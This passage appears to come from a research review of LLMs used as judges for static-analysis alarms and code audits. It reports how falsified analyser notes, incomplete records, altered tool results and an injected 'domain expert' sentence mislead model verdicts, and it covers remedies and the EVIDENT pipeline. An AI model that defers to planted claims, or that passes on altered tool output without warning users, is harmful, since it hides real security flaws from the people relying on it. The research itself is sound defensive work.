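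### Better evidence or better code?

The Tencent results raise a similar doubt. LLM4SA is a hybrid system, but the only computed claim it gives the model is the alarm. It mainly adds raw material, namely the functions that call the suspicious code and the functions that the code calls. It still removed 84–96% of the false alarms, compared with 26–52% for the basic prompt. The benefit of these pipelines may therefore come more from using a program to choose what the model reads than from telling the model what the program concluded.

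Xiong and Zhang found something similar when they let the model choose which code to read. On C and C++ alarms from after its training cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4 identified 36.4% of the false alarms with a plain prompt and 95.5% as an agent that could explore the project. They attribute the gain mainly to moving between files and working over several turns, rather than to a longer prompt. Both versions had the same alarms, but the agent had a better chance of finding the code needed to judge them.

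It is uncertain how far these scores carry over to other projects. Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that models may remember the answers to public test sets, and hand-labelled four new sets of warnings to avoid this. The best model's F1 ranged from 0.52 on one set to 0.96 on another. Having models debate each other, or taking the most common of several answers, mostly did not help. A team that wants to use an LLM for triage would do well to label a sample of its own alarms first.

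### Finding defects without an alarm to judge

In *Combining Large Language Models with Static Analyzers for Code Review Generation*, Jaoua, Ben Sghaier and Sahraoui (2025) compared the same reviewer with and without analysers' findings to see whether the findings improved its comments on changes to Java code. The reviewer was CodeLlama 7B, a small model that they had trained on human reviews. The findings came from PMD and Checkstyle, two analysers that apply fixed rules about style and common errors.

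The researchers combined the model with static analysers in three ways. They trained one version of the model on a mixture of its own comments and the analysers' comments, and gave another version the analysers' findings in its prompt. In the third method, they just joined the analyser's comment to the model's.

Putting the analysers' findings in the prompt gave the most accurate comments of the three methods, clearly better than the model alone but less accurate than the analysers' own. The retrained model and the joined outputs were about as accurate as the model alone. For coverage, meaning how many of a change's issues a review raises, the retrained model ranked first of the five reviewers in 49% of cases but often last in the others. The model with findings in its prompt was more consistent, ranking first or second in 70% of cases. Joining the outputs helped only a little, and the two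 parts sometimes contradicted each other. In one review, the analyser flagged an import as unused and the model called the same import a good addition.

Another example shows how a finding can influence a review. A programmer had set an account's ID to the current time, using a variable called `v`. The analyser flagged only the short name. Given this finding in its prompt, the model repeated it, suggested a better name, and added that the time might be a poor choice for a unique ID, a problem the analyser had no rule for.

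The test favoured the analysers, however, because it included only changes on which both an analyser and the model had made comments that another LLM, Llama 3 70B, had rated highly for relevance. In ordinary use, many findings would be irrelevant, and the reviewer would have to ignore them. Llama also graded most of the results. Two people checked the accuracy of a tenth of them and largely agreed with Llama's grades, but the coverage rankings depend mainly on those grades.

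Evidence about security flaws is less encouraging. When Liu and Gao had two versions of a DeepSeek model audit single C and C++ functions, accurate notes from an analyser raised accuracy by only 0.02, which could be due to chance. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a small model may miss a rule violation that an analyser always catches, while a stronger model already given the whole function gains little from a description of it.

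Of the studies in this section that test an LLM's verdicts or comments, only these two include a control in which the model sees the code and nothing from the analyser:

| Study | Task | What varies | Code-only control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Yu and colleagues | Judge alarms | The whole pipeline, and parts of LLM4PFA | No |
| Du, Feng and colleagues | Judge alarms | The prompt or the whole pipeline | No |
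| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Judge alarms | Trace, rules and checklist together | No |
| Xiong and Zhang | Judge alarms | Whether the model can explore the project | No |
| Deshapriya and colleagues | Judge alarms | The model and how it reaches an answer | No |
| Li and colleagues | Judge alarms | Whether the LLM or the analyser decides | No |
| Jaoua and colleagues | Write review comments | Whether and how the analyser contributes | Yes |
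| Liu and Gao | Find security flaws | The analyser's notes | Yes |

Neither of the two controlled studies covers a strong model looking for defects that span many files, which is where an analyser should help most. A direct test would give such a model a whole project, include the analyser's findings in half of the runs, and count the defects the model finds and the false alarms it raises.

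## What does the judge do when the evidence is wrong?

An LLM judge often follows false evidence, even when the prompt also contains the code or text that contradicts it. How often depends on the model and on what the evidence claims. When Liu and Gao gave models false notes about code, the models tended to check false alarms but accept false assurances, so the assurances caused missed problems while the alarms did little harm. This pattern can reverse in other settings.

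### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of security fixes. Each pair contains a function with a known vulnerability and the same function after the fix, so a good auditor would flag the first and clear the second. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI). The main results come from 187 of the pairs, and they used the other 729 to develop and test remedies.

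One function, from the multimedia software gpac, uses a number called `pps_id` as an array index. The vulnerable version rejects numbers that are too large but lets negative ones through, and the fix adds the missing check. An honest note and a falsified one about the vulnerable version look like this (the true one is a paraphrase):

| Form | Note about the array access |
|---|---|
| True | The function does not guarantee that `pps_id` is at least 0 |
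| Falsified | "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)" |

Line 12 contains only `return -1;`, so a model that looked at the cited line would see no such check. Liu and Gao designed their false assurances so that reading the function was enough to refute them. For patched functions, they wrote false warnings instead, restoring the warning that the fix had made obsolete and deleting any mention of the new check. Where the fix had removed no warning, they claimed that a real check did not protect the operation.

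Each model audited the same functions under up to six conditions:

| Notes in the prompt | Versions | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 374 |
| All true notes | Both | 374 |
| True notes on the operations the fix concerns | Both | 189 |
| True notes on other operations | Both | 183 |
| False assurances | Vulnerable | 83 |
| False alarms | Patched | 97 |

The most informative comparison is between false and true notes about the same operations. Both direct the model to the same place in the code, so the mere presence of a note can't explain a difference in the verdicts. That difference still combines two effects. In the gpac example, the falsified note adds a false claim and also replaces a true warning.

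### What the notes did to the verdicts

True notes made little difference. Showing all of them produced a gain of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.07. Showing only the notes on operations that the fix concerned produced slightly larger gains, 0.06 for deepseek-chat and 0.04 for deepseek-flash, but these could also be due to chance. True notes about other operations had no effect.

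False notes had opposite effects depending on their direction. The table shows the four configurations that the researchers ran first, with true notes about the same operations as the baseline:

| Model | Flaws found: true notes → false assurances | Patched functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
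| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and found one that it had missed. deepseek-v4-pro showed a similar drop, but it was measured on only 29 functions and is not significant. Of seven models added later, four found significantly fewer flaws. The share they found fell by 19 percentage points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max.

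False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it in two. When deepseek-chat received false alarms about patched functions, it cleared eight that it had wrongly flagged when given true notes, and it did not wrongly flag any that it had cleared with true notes. Apparently the model looked at the cited operation, found the check that was reported missing, and was more confident in the function than if the note had listed the check.

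### Measuring deference in each direction

Accuracy can hide deference. With true notes, qwen-plus called 77% of the functions vulnerable. A model like that has little room to move further towards "vulnerable", and it will flag many real flaws whatever the notes claim. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards the notes' own claim:

Δ_assurance = P(SAFE | false assurances) − P(SAFE | true notes), for vulnerable functions

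Δ_alarm = P(VULNERABLE | false alarms) − P(VULNERABLE | true notes), for patched functions

A = Δ_assurance − Δ_alarm

Each Δ is between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the false notes pushed verdicts away from their claim. The asymmetry A is positive if false assurances pull verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms do. For deepseek-chat, the table above implies a Δ_assurance of about 0.11 and a Δ_alarm of about −0.12, so A is about 0.23. The exact value is slightly lower because two of the ten lost flaws ended with no verdict instead of SAFE.

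The researchers devised this measure after seeing the results for the first four configurations, where A averaged +0.13. They then wrote down a hypothesis, finalized the analysis script and ran seven new models. A averaged +0.16 across the new models, with a 95% confidence interval of +0.10 to +0.24, and was positive for six of the seven. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged nearly everything, and neither kind of false note affected its judgments. The researchers registered the hypothesis and script internally, and no outside party confirmed the date.

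In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function SAFE or VULNERABLE. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 percentage points more of the flaws when the label was VULNERABLE than when it was SAFE, but its false alarm rate on sound functions was also 32 points higher. Across all the cues in the study, which included the author's reputation and the wording of the task, the rates of detection and false alarms rose almost one for one. The researchers compare the effect to a volume knob because the cues change how readily a model flags code, but not how well it tells good code from bad.

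Liu and Gao's notes moved verdicts more in one direction than the other, so their effect was not only a matter of strength. The difference probably arises because a note about line 12 gives the model something specific to check, whereas a label on a whole function does not.

### Why assurances get less scrutiny

The models' written answers suggest a mechanism. When given a false alarm, a model typically went to the cited operation, quoted the check and called the note a false positive. When given a false assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on to other operations. Deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%, by a conservative count based on key phrases. For the early configurations, two LLM annotators estimated the rates at 70–81% for false alarms and 43–50% for false assurances. Their labels agreed with a human's on a small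 sample.

Perhaps false assurances are simply harder to refute. To refute an alarm about a missing check, a model has to find one check. To refute an assurance, it has to establish that no such check exists. Liu and Gao tested this by asking deepseek-chat, in a separate call, to compare each claim with the code:

| Claim | Share the model refuted |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| False alarm | 79% |
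| True assurance | 2% |
| True warning | 45% |

So the model could refute most false assurances when asked, and it rarely rejected true ones. In the audits, it mostly failed to check them. Difficulty may still be part of the explanation, though. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance for 36 vulnerable functions, but every false alarm for 48 patched ones. Only one model was tested this way.

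qwen-plus behaved differently. It disputed false assurances more often than false alarms (45% against 36%), and on the main set they didn't mislead it. But on 300 pairs that the researchers used later, false assurances lowered its detection from 89% to 78%. A model that looks immune on one sample may not be immune on the next.

The study's design limits how far these figures apply. Liu and Gao constructed the false notes themselves, and a production analyser would make different errors and word its output differently. The prompt also described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which gave the models a reason to trust it. That description covered alarms as well, so it can't easily explain the asymmetry, but it may have made the models more deferential overall. The models received each function in isolation, all the code was C or C++, and most configurations ran without reasoning.

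False assurances that occur in practice may be harder to catch than the constructed ones. In the Android driver, a judge that saw only the function could not refute the claim that `n` is at most 16, because `count` is declared in another file.

### Evidence that is silent

Evidence can mislead without containing a false statement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studies judges that check whether a cited document is still in force. It uses RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because their publisher records which RFC replaces which. For each of 48 replacements, the study includes one answer that wrongly cites the replaced RFC and three correct answers, which test for false alarms. The judge sees the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer RFC, without any sentences that say one RFC replaces another. In most conditions,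 the judge also sees a line from a record of replacements.

With a correct record, the judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the record's entries, so a lookup for those 24 citations returned "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught:

| What the judge had besides the texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
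|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| The "in force" line, labelled as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| The "in force" line, with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Every judge did much worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The wording "no replacement recorded" is true, since the record contained no replacement, but it was nearly as harmful as the false "in force". The judges made no comment on most of the citations they missed. When the researchers let judges report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24, but the others rarely or never did.

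Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete helped every judge except Gemma recover, but it also brought back an error that the record had prevented. An RFC can remain in force after a newer one updates it, and judges sometimes mistake the update for a replacement. GPT-5.5 made this mistake for 8 of 48 documents when it had only the texts, for none when it also had the record, and for 8 again when the record came with the warning. The record was correct about all 48, so a judge that weighed it against the texts case by case would have had no reason to change its answers. GPT-5.5 seems to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts. These results come from one collection of documents and only 24 altered entries, although the drop recurred when the researchers deleted a different, partly overlapping half.

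Agents that call tools also handle errors worse when the tool doesn't report them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents responded as if something was wrong 91.3% of the time after an error message, but only 58.8% of the time after a plausible wrong value. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where there were none, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values by chance. A judge likewise gets no error message when an analyser misses a bug.

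### When false alarms do more damage

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found the opposite asymmetry. Their judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to assess whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt that contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. It said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and determined "with confidence" that it met all the requirements, or that it left some unmet.

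The false sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the dataset. On four of five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated correctly but still failed the work, deferring to the expert.

Judges may defer most to whichever claim takes more work to refute, which would explain both this result and Liu and Gao's, though the two seem to contradict each other. A judge can refute a report that "some requirements" are unmet only by confirming every requirement, because the report names none, but a single failure refutes a report that all are met. For notes about code, an assurance is harder to refute than an alarm, because the judge must search the whole path rather than find one existing check. The explanation also fits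 the dataset that went against the trend, which consists of fixes to real software projects. The record of the agent's work in that dataset often included passing tests, which make a false report of failure easy to dismiss. Neither study tested this explanation, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the judges may also have seen that dataset in training.

If this is right, a builder should worry less about whether evidence is favorable than about how specific it is. A judge can quickly check "Index may exceed 15 on line 5" but not "Security scan failed".

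The judges also failed differently. Liu and Gao's models mostly did not investigate, whereas Brown and colleagues' stronger judges often investigated, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. A panel of LLMs classified 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's this way. The open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented a reason for the new verdict.

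In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in agents that answer questions rather than judge. They altered the results that 14 models received from three kinds of tool. On average, the models used the altered content in their answers in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another LLM and 35.5% for code output. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the runs in which they went on to report a wrong result from code. Across search and code, the models warned the user in their final answers in only 4.2% of the cases where they used altered content.

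How the evidence arrives can also matter. Six of these models adopted 40.2% of wrong arithmetic results when they came from a code tool the model had called, but 1.8% when the same results came as information from the user. For search results, the two rates were almost the same (75.4% and 77.4%). Models may scrutinize numbers they can recompute more closely when the numbers arrive in the prompt, but the two set-ups also differed in whether the model could call the tool, so the gap may not be due to the source alone.

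Using a stronger model does not reliably prevent errors caused by wrong evidence. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally resisted altered results better, but not for every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the reverse for agents that consulted a neural network trained to classify linked items, such as research papers. The stronger the agent's model, the more completely it adopted the tool's answers, even where the agent had better alternatives of its own. But judges sometimes disregard a supplied reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training, as *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found.

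### Which remedies work?

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the same notes. The table gives the change in deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances, compared with plain notes. Any second figure comes from functions they had not used to choose the remedy.

| Remedy | Change under false assurances | On new functions |
|---|---|---|
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | +0.18 | +0.08, not significant |
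| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +0.11, not significant | |
| Print the source line beside each note that cites it | No effect | |
| Remove all assurances | No effect | |
| Ask for a verdict before showing the notes | +0.05 | |
| Check each claim in a separate call and withhold refuted ones | +0.06 | |
| Check each claim in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | +0.13 | +0.12, p = 0.002 |
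| Ask for a verdict first, then show notes checked in a separate call | +0.06 | |

Presenting assurances as claims to verify seemed to work very well at first. It raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, and the result passed a strict statistical test (p = 0.001). On a fresh set of functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Liu and Gao had picked this remedy as the best of four using the same functions on which they measured the first gain, so luck had probably inflated that gain. After that, they developed remedies on one set of functions and tested the final choice once on another.

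Printing the source lines had no effect on the models, even though the printed line contradicted the false note. Removing all assurances didn't help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

Checking the notes in a separate call worked better. This call receives the function and the notes, and labels each claim "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear", citing the line of code that decides it. The auditing call then receives the confirmed notes, the unclear ones marked as such, and a list of claims that the code contradicts. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. It caught 23 flaws it had previously missed and missed 6 it had previously caught, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change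 was significant.

This remedy doubles the number of calls. It also passes every claim through a checker that refuted 45% of the true warnings in the earlier test, so it could discard useful warnings. Checking only the assurances might avoid that, but Liu and Gao did not try it. For the driver, the checker could at best answer "unclear" unless it was given the file that declares `count`.

Asking the model for a verdict before showing it the notes did little to counter false assurances. But it was the only remedy that made true notes measurably useful, with a gain of 0.05 when the model saw all of them (p = 0.023). The researchers did not confirm this result on new functions.

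Instructions had mixed results in other studies. Brown and colleagues added one line telling the judge that any earlier verdict in its input might be unreliable and to reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts that the false sentence overturned fell from 18% to 5%. But the sentence had also led judges to correct 30% of their wrong verdicts, and with the added line this fell to 12%. About a third of such corrections came from a better investigation, so the instruction suppressed some good reasoning as well as deference. The researchers regard the improvement as a best case because they knew what kind of cue the line had to counter. When Yang and colleagues told agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, adoption of wrong results fell from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

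### People make similar mistakes

Automation bias is the human version of this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. People with this bias may overlook problems that a system fails to flag or act on its incorrect advice.

Wrong suggestions can affect people more than they affected the models in the LLM studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had simulated the system, making its first ten suggestions correct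 to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

Researchers have explained the human bias as a problem of attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people skip independent verification most when they are under heavy mental load. This resembles Liu and Gao's account, in which an assurance lets the model stop examining one operation and turn to others. But the model's behavior may have a different cause. Liu and Gao point out that a trained tendency to agree could also explain their results.

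Liu and Gao's code-auditing models usually checked false alarms and dismissed them, but false alarms can mislead people. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched for cancers with incorrect computer cues raised more false alarms than people with no cues. *Black Box Warning*, a review of LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors.

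People also learn from experience with a tool. Frequent false alarms can make operators respond more slowly or not at all, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the cry wolf phenomenon. An LLM judge that starts each review with a fresh prompt has no such history, so false alarms in earlier reviews won't make it less responsive to a noisy analyser. It also won't learn that a particular kind of assurance is often wrong unless someone puts the tool's track record in the prompt.

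### How much false evidence is too much?

Evidence that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having if it helps enough when it is right. *Automation* compared people doing the same tasks with and without an automated aid. The aid modestly improved performance when it made no error but caused people to miss events when it failed. Similarly, *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents that benefit from accurate tools can do worse with persistently misleading ones than with no feedback.

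Liu and Gao's figures allow a rough break-even calculation. Let d be the share of flaws that a judge finds without notes, g the gain from true notes on flawed functions, and q the share of flawed functions whose notes are falsely reassuring. For deepseek-chat, false assurances cost 0.11 relative to true notes, so:

detection with notes = d + g − 0.11q

The notes help as long as q, the share of them that are false, is below g/0.11, where g is the gain from true notes. With true notes about the right operations, deepseek-chat gained 0.06 on vulnerable functions, which puts the limit at 55%. With all true notes, it gained only 0.02, averaged over vulnerable and patched functions, which lowers the limit to 18%. These percentages are only illustrative, because neither gain is distinguishable from zero. If the real gain is zero, any false assurances do harm.

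The same calculation for the RFCs shows that a better judge may tolerate fewer errors in the record. Of the 24 citations whose entries the researchers deleted, GPT-5.5 caught 23 from the texts alone, all 24 with the correct record and 9 with the incomplete one. With the correct record it caught one more than from the texts and fifteen more than with the incomplete record, so the record helps only if fewer than 1 in 15 replacements, or about 7%, are missing. For Claude Opus 4.5, which caught only 17 from the texts, the differences were seven and fifteen, so its limit is 47%. These limits are very rough because there are so few citations, and they leave out the false alarms that the record prevented.

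In both calculations, q is not the tool's overall error rate. Suppose an analyser writes one note for each of 1,000 functions, ten of which are flawed, and its only errors are about eight of the flawed ones. Its notes are 99.2% accurate, but q is 80%. This is quite plausible, because an analyser's errors are not spread at random. One that ignores conversions from 64 to 32 bits will be right about the many functions where the conversion is harmless and wrong about those where it causes the bug.

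## Who should have the last word, the judge or the tool?

For dismissing alarms, the evidence favours giving the tool the last word, as long as one exists that can check the alarm. Li and colleagues compared LLM and tool decisions on 200 alarms about Android drivers. Every system that left the decision to an LLM dismissed real bugs, while their own pipeline, EVIDENT, left it to an analyser and dismissed none. With most models, EVIDENT also left people more false alarms to review, so the choice depends on how much harm a missed bug would do.

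### Why dismissing is harder than confirming

One failing run is enough to confirm an alarm, but dismissing it requires showing that no run fails. Running the Android driver with a count of −4,294,967,279, for example, makes the loop write past the end of `items`. Harmless runs can't show that the driver is safe, because `count` has about 18 quintillion possible values and a single bad one makes it unsafe. An LLM that dismisses the alarm is claiming that every value is safe, and its argument can be persuasive even if it overlooks one that isn't.

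*SoK* (2026) analyses the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and fix bugs. Teams could earn points by assessing 13 analyser reports, eight valid and five invalid. Three teams confirmed a report only if they had an input that crashed the program. They could not dismiss invalid reports, because failing to find a crash does not prove that a report is wrong. Two of these teams made no mistakes, though one of them assessed only one report, and the third wrongly matched crashes to two invalid reports. Two other teams relied on an LLM's judgment and assessed all 13. They got ten and nine right, compared with the eight they would have got right by calling every report valid.

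Both kinds of claim become less certain when the judge sees only part of the program. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, give an example that works like this one:

```
int first_value(struct record *rec) {
    int *start = rec->data;
    memset(rec, 0, sizeof(*rec));
    return start[0];
}
```

The third line fills the structure `rec` with zeros. If `data` is an array inside the structure, the function always returns zero. If `data` is a pointer to memory elsewhere, that memory keeps its old contents and the function may return anything. The definition of `record` is in another file, so the fragment alone doesn't show which case applies.

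Liu and colleagues call each way of filling in the missing code a completion. A fragment has a bug if at least one admissible completion triggers it, and is safe only if every admissible completion is safe. Both verdicts therefore depend on which completions count as admissible. They discuss an AI-written report of an overflow in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. The code checks the length of the text before copying it, so the overflow could happen only if a helper function left off the text's end marker or misreported its length. Few programmers would accept that as a bug. A judge that reads fragments constantly makes assumptions about the missing code, usually without stating them.

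### How EVIDENT divides the work

EVIDENT makes the LLM write down its assumptions as code. The analyser, Frama-C/Eva, can account for every possible run, but doing this for a whole driver and the kernel around it takes too much computation. Analysing only the suspect function takes much less, but leaves out what the rest of the program guarantees. So the LLM writes a harness that supplies the missing context for one alarm.

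The alarm comes from another analyser. It names the untrusted input, the suspect operation, the steps between them (here `request` → `n` → `i` → `items[i]`) and the chain of function calls. The LLM looks up definitions in the kernel source, picks a function in that chain as the entry point, builds the objects that the function expects and calls it. For the simplified driver, the harness might look like this:

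```
struct request r;
r.count = abstract_value(r.count);
for (int i = 0; i < 128; i++)
    r.value[i] = abstract_value(r.value[i]);
set_items(&r);
```

Here `abstract_value` stands for every value the variable's type allows, so the LLM decides which inputs to set but not what values they can hold. The driver code and its declarations come from the kernel.

Eva then works out what each variable could be. Its ranges may be too wide, but they never leave out a possible value:

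| Point in the code | Possible values |
|---|---|
| `count` on entry | −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1 |
| `count` after the check | −2⁶³ to 16 |
| `n` after the conversion to 32 bits | −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1 |
| `i` inside the loop | 1 to 2³¹ − 2 |

The index can exceed 15, so the alarm is valid. An LLM-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug, and the vendor has a patch for it.

The same mistake could enter through the harness. An LLM might reasonably guess that `count` is normally between 0 and 16 and write that range into the code. Then `i` never exceeds 15, and Eva correctly reports that this harness has no error, although the driver does. EVIDENT therefore checks each harness before it accepts Eva's result:

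| Check | What it requires | A mistake it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | Inputs still have their full range when the kernel code starts | The LLM gave an index its full range, then added a bounds check before calling the driver |
| Sink reachability | The analysis reaches the suspect operation | The LLM built an object with the wrong layout, so the analysis broke off early and found nothing |
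| Path reachability | The analysis doesn't skip a reported step and then reach a later one | The LLM left a callback empty, so the code took a fallback route to the suspect operation |

If a harness fails, the LLM gets the diagnosis and tries again. EVIDENT dismisses an alarm only if the harness passes all three checks and Eva rules out the error. It keeps the alarm if Eva can't rule out the error, if the analysis runs out of time or if the LLM never produces a valid harness.

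Many errors in this design therefore only lengthen the review list. For example, a harness that enters the code close to the suspect line skips any checks in earlier functions, which can preserve a false alarm but can't hide a bug. But the three checks on the harness don't prove that it covers every dangerous run, because they look for particular mistakes and an LLM could make others.

### EVIDENT against three LLM judges

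Li and colleagues used 200 alarms from two analysers to compare EVIDENT with two systems in which an LLM decides. Forty of the alarms were real bugs.

One was BugLens, which Li and Pei (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, had built for kernel alarms. It asks the LLM to work in steps:

- Find the conditions under which the program reaches the suspect operation.
- Trace the value backwards and collect every check on it.
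- Work out when each check applies and what range it leaves.
- Decide whether the checks together prevent the error.

BugLens normally begins by checking whether the error would do any harm. Li and colleagues turned off this step because their labels recorded only whether the error could occur.

The other was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could search the complete kernel source and abstain if the evidence was insufficient. They also ran a cautious version, which was instructed to prioritize avoiding missed bugs and to keep an alarm when in doubt. Each system judged every alarm three times, and the majority outcome counted.

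| Model | System | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, cautious | 123 | 11 | 76.0% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 69.0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% | 72% |
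| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 67.0% | 79% |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 77.5% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 59.0% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 32.0% | 54% |

EVIDENT has the highest balanced accuracy with every model. Its plain accuracy is the lowest of the four GPT-5.5 systems, and it is also lower than BugLens's with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1. But plain accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that dismissed all 200 alarms would score 80%, more than any system in the table.

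Telling Codex to be cautious kept it from dismissing seven bugs and added only one false alarm, so the instruction was well worth adding. Even with it, Codex dismissed more than a quarter of the bugs.

A weaker model made EVIDENT less useful but did not make it miss bugs. EVIDENT failed to finish analyzing one alarm with GPT-5.5 and 47 with GPT-5.4 mini. It dismissed 64–68% of the false alarms it finished analyzing, whichever model wrote the harness.

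BugLens had looked much safer in its original evaluation. Li and Pei tested it on 120 alarms, 22 of them real bugs, and found that it missed none of the bugs with o3-mini, the best of six models. But with the same design, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 12 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 13. The models tended to treat the presence of a check as proof of safety, without working out whether the program could bypass it. Asking them to look for checks could make this worse. With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed only one bug, though it kept 51 of the 98 false alarms.

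Evidence from outside this research group is mixed. Xiong and Zhang gave their best agent 1,411 real vulnerabilities from the OWASP Benchmark, and it dismissed 314 of them (22%). It dismissed almost none of the injection flaws, in which a user's text reaches a command or query, but it dismissed 77% of the weak cryptography and 85% of the weak hashing, often as matters of good practice. On the recent C and C++ alarms, the same agent removed nearly all the false ones and dismissed only one of 28 real ones. Some of those alarms were simple, such as warnings about unused variables. Xiong and Zhang still advise against letting such agents suppress alarms automatically.

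### Code as seen and code as run

LLM judges also keep false alarms that an analyser can dismiss, sometimes because the source code differs from the program that runs. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, the kernel contains two versions of a function, simplified here:

```
#if IS_ENABLED(CONFIG_USE_Q6_32CH_SUPPORT)
bool supports_32_channels() { return true; }
#else
bool supports_32_channels() { return false; }
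#endif
```

The suspect operation runs only if this function returns true. The setting was off in the kernel under review, so the compiler kept the second version and the operation could never run. A judge reading the source sees both versions, and the condition that depends on them is about 100 lines before the suspect operation. EVIDENT compiles the harness with the kernel's actual settings, so Eva analyzes only the version that runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that giving the LLM the settings could also resolve this case.

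In another case, a loop copied as many values as the user asked for, up to a limit, into arrays. The limit and the array size were defined in different places. As the judge in BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini recognised that it had to compare the two numbers, but it never looked them up, and it kept the alarm. In EVIDENT, the same model wrote a harness that passed the checks. Both numbers were 18, and Eva dismissed the alarm.

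### How much should the model control?

Li and colleagues also tested three versions of EVIDENT that gave GPT-5.5 more freedom:

| Version | False alarms dismissed | Bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| LLM chooses the input values, no checks on the harness | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs have their full range, no checks on the harness | 99 | 1 |
| Full system, but the LLM sees Eva's result and decides | 98 | 4 |
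| Full system, Eva decides | 102 | 0 |

On these alarms, the rule about input values saved eight of the nine bugs, and the checks and repairs saved the other one. The checks and repairs may matter more with other models or code.

In the version where the LLM decides, GPT-5.5 received the alarm, the accepted harness, Eva's output and access to the kernel source. It dismissed four fewer false alarms than Eva did, although it could have used its wider knowledge to dismiss those that Eva was too imprecise to rule out. It also dismissed four real bugs that Eva had flagged. In three of them, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers. In the fourth, it judged the operation safe and disregarded Eva's alarm.

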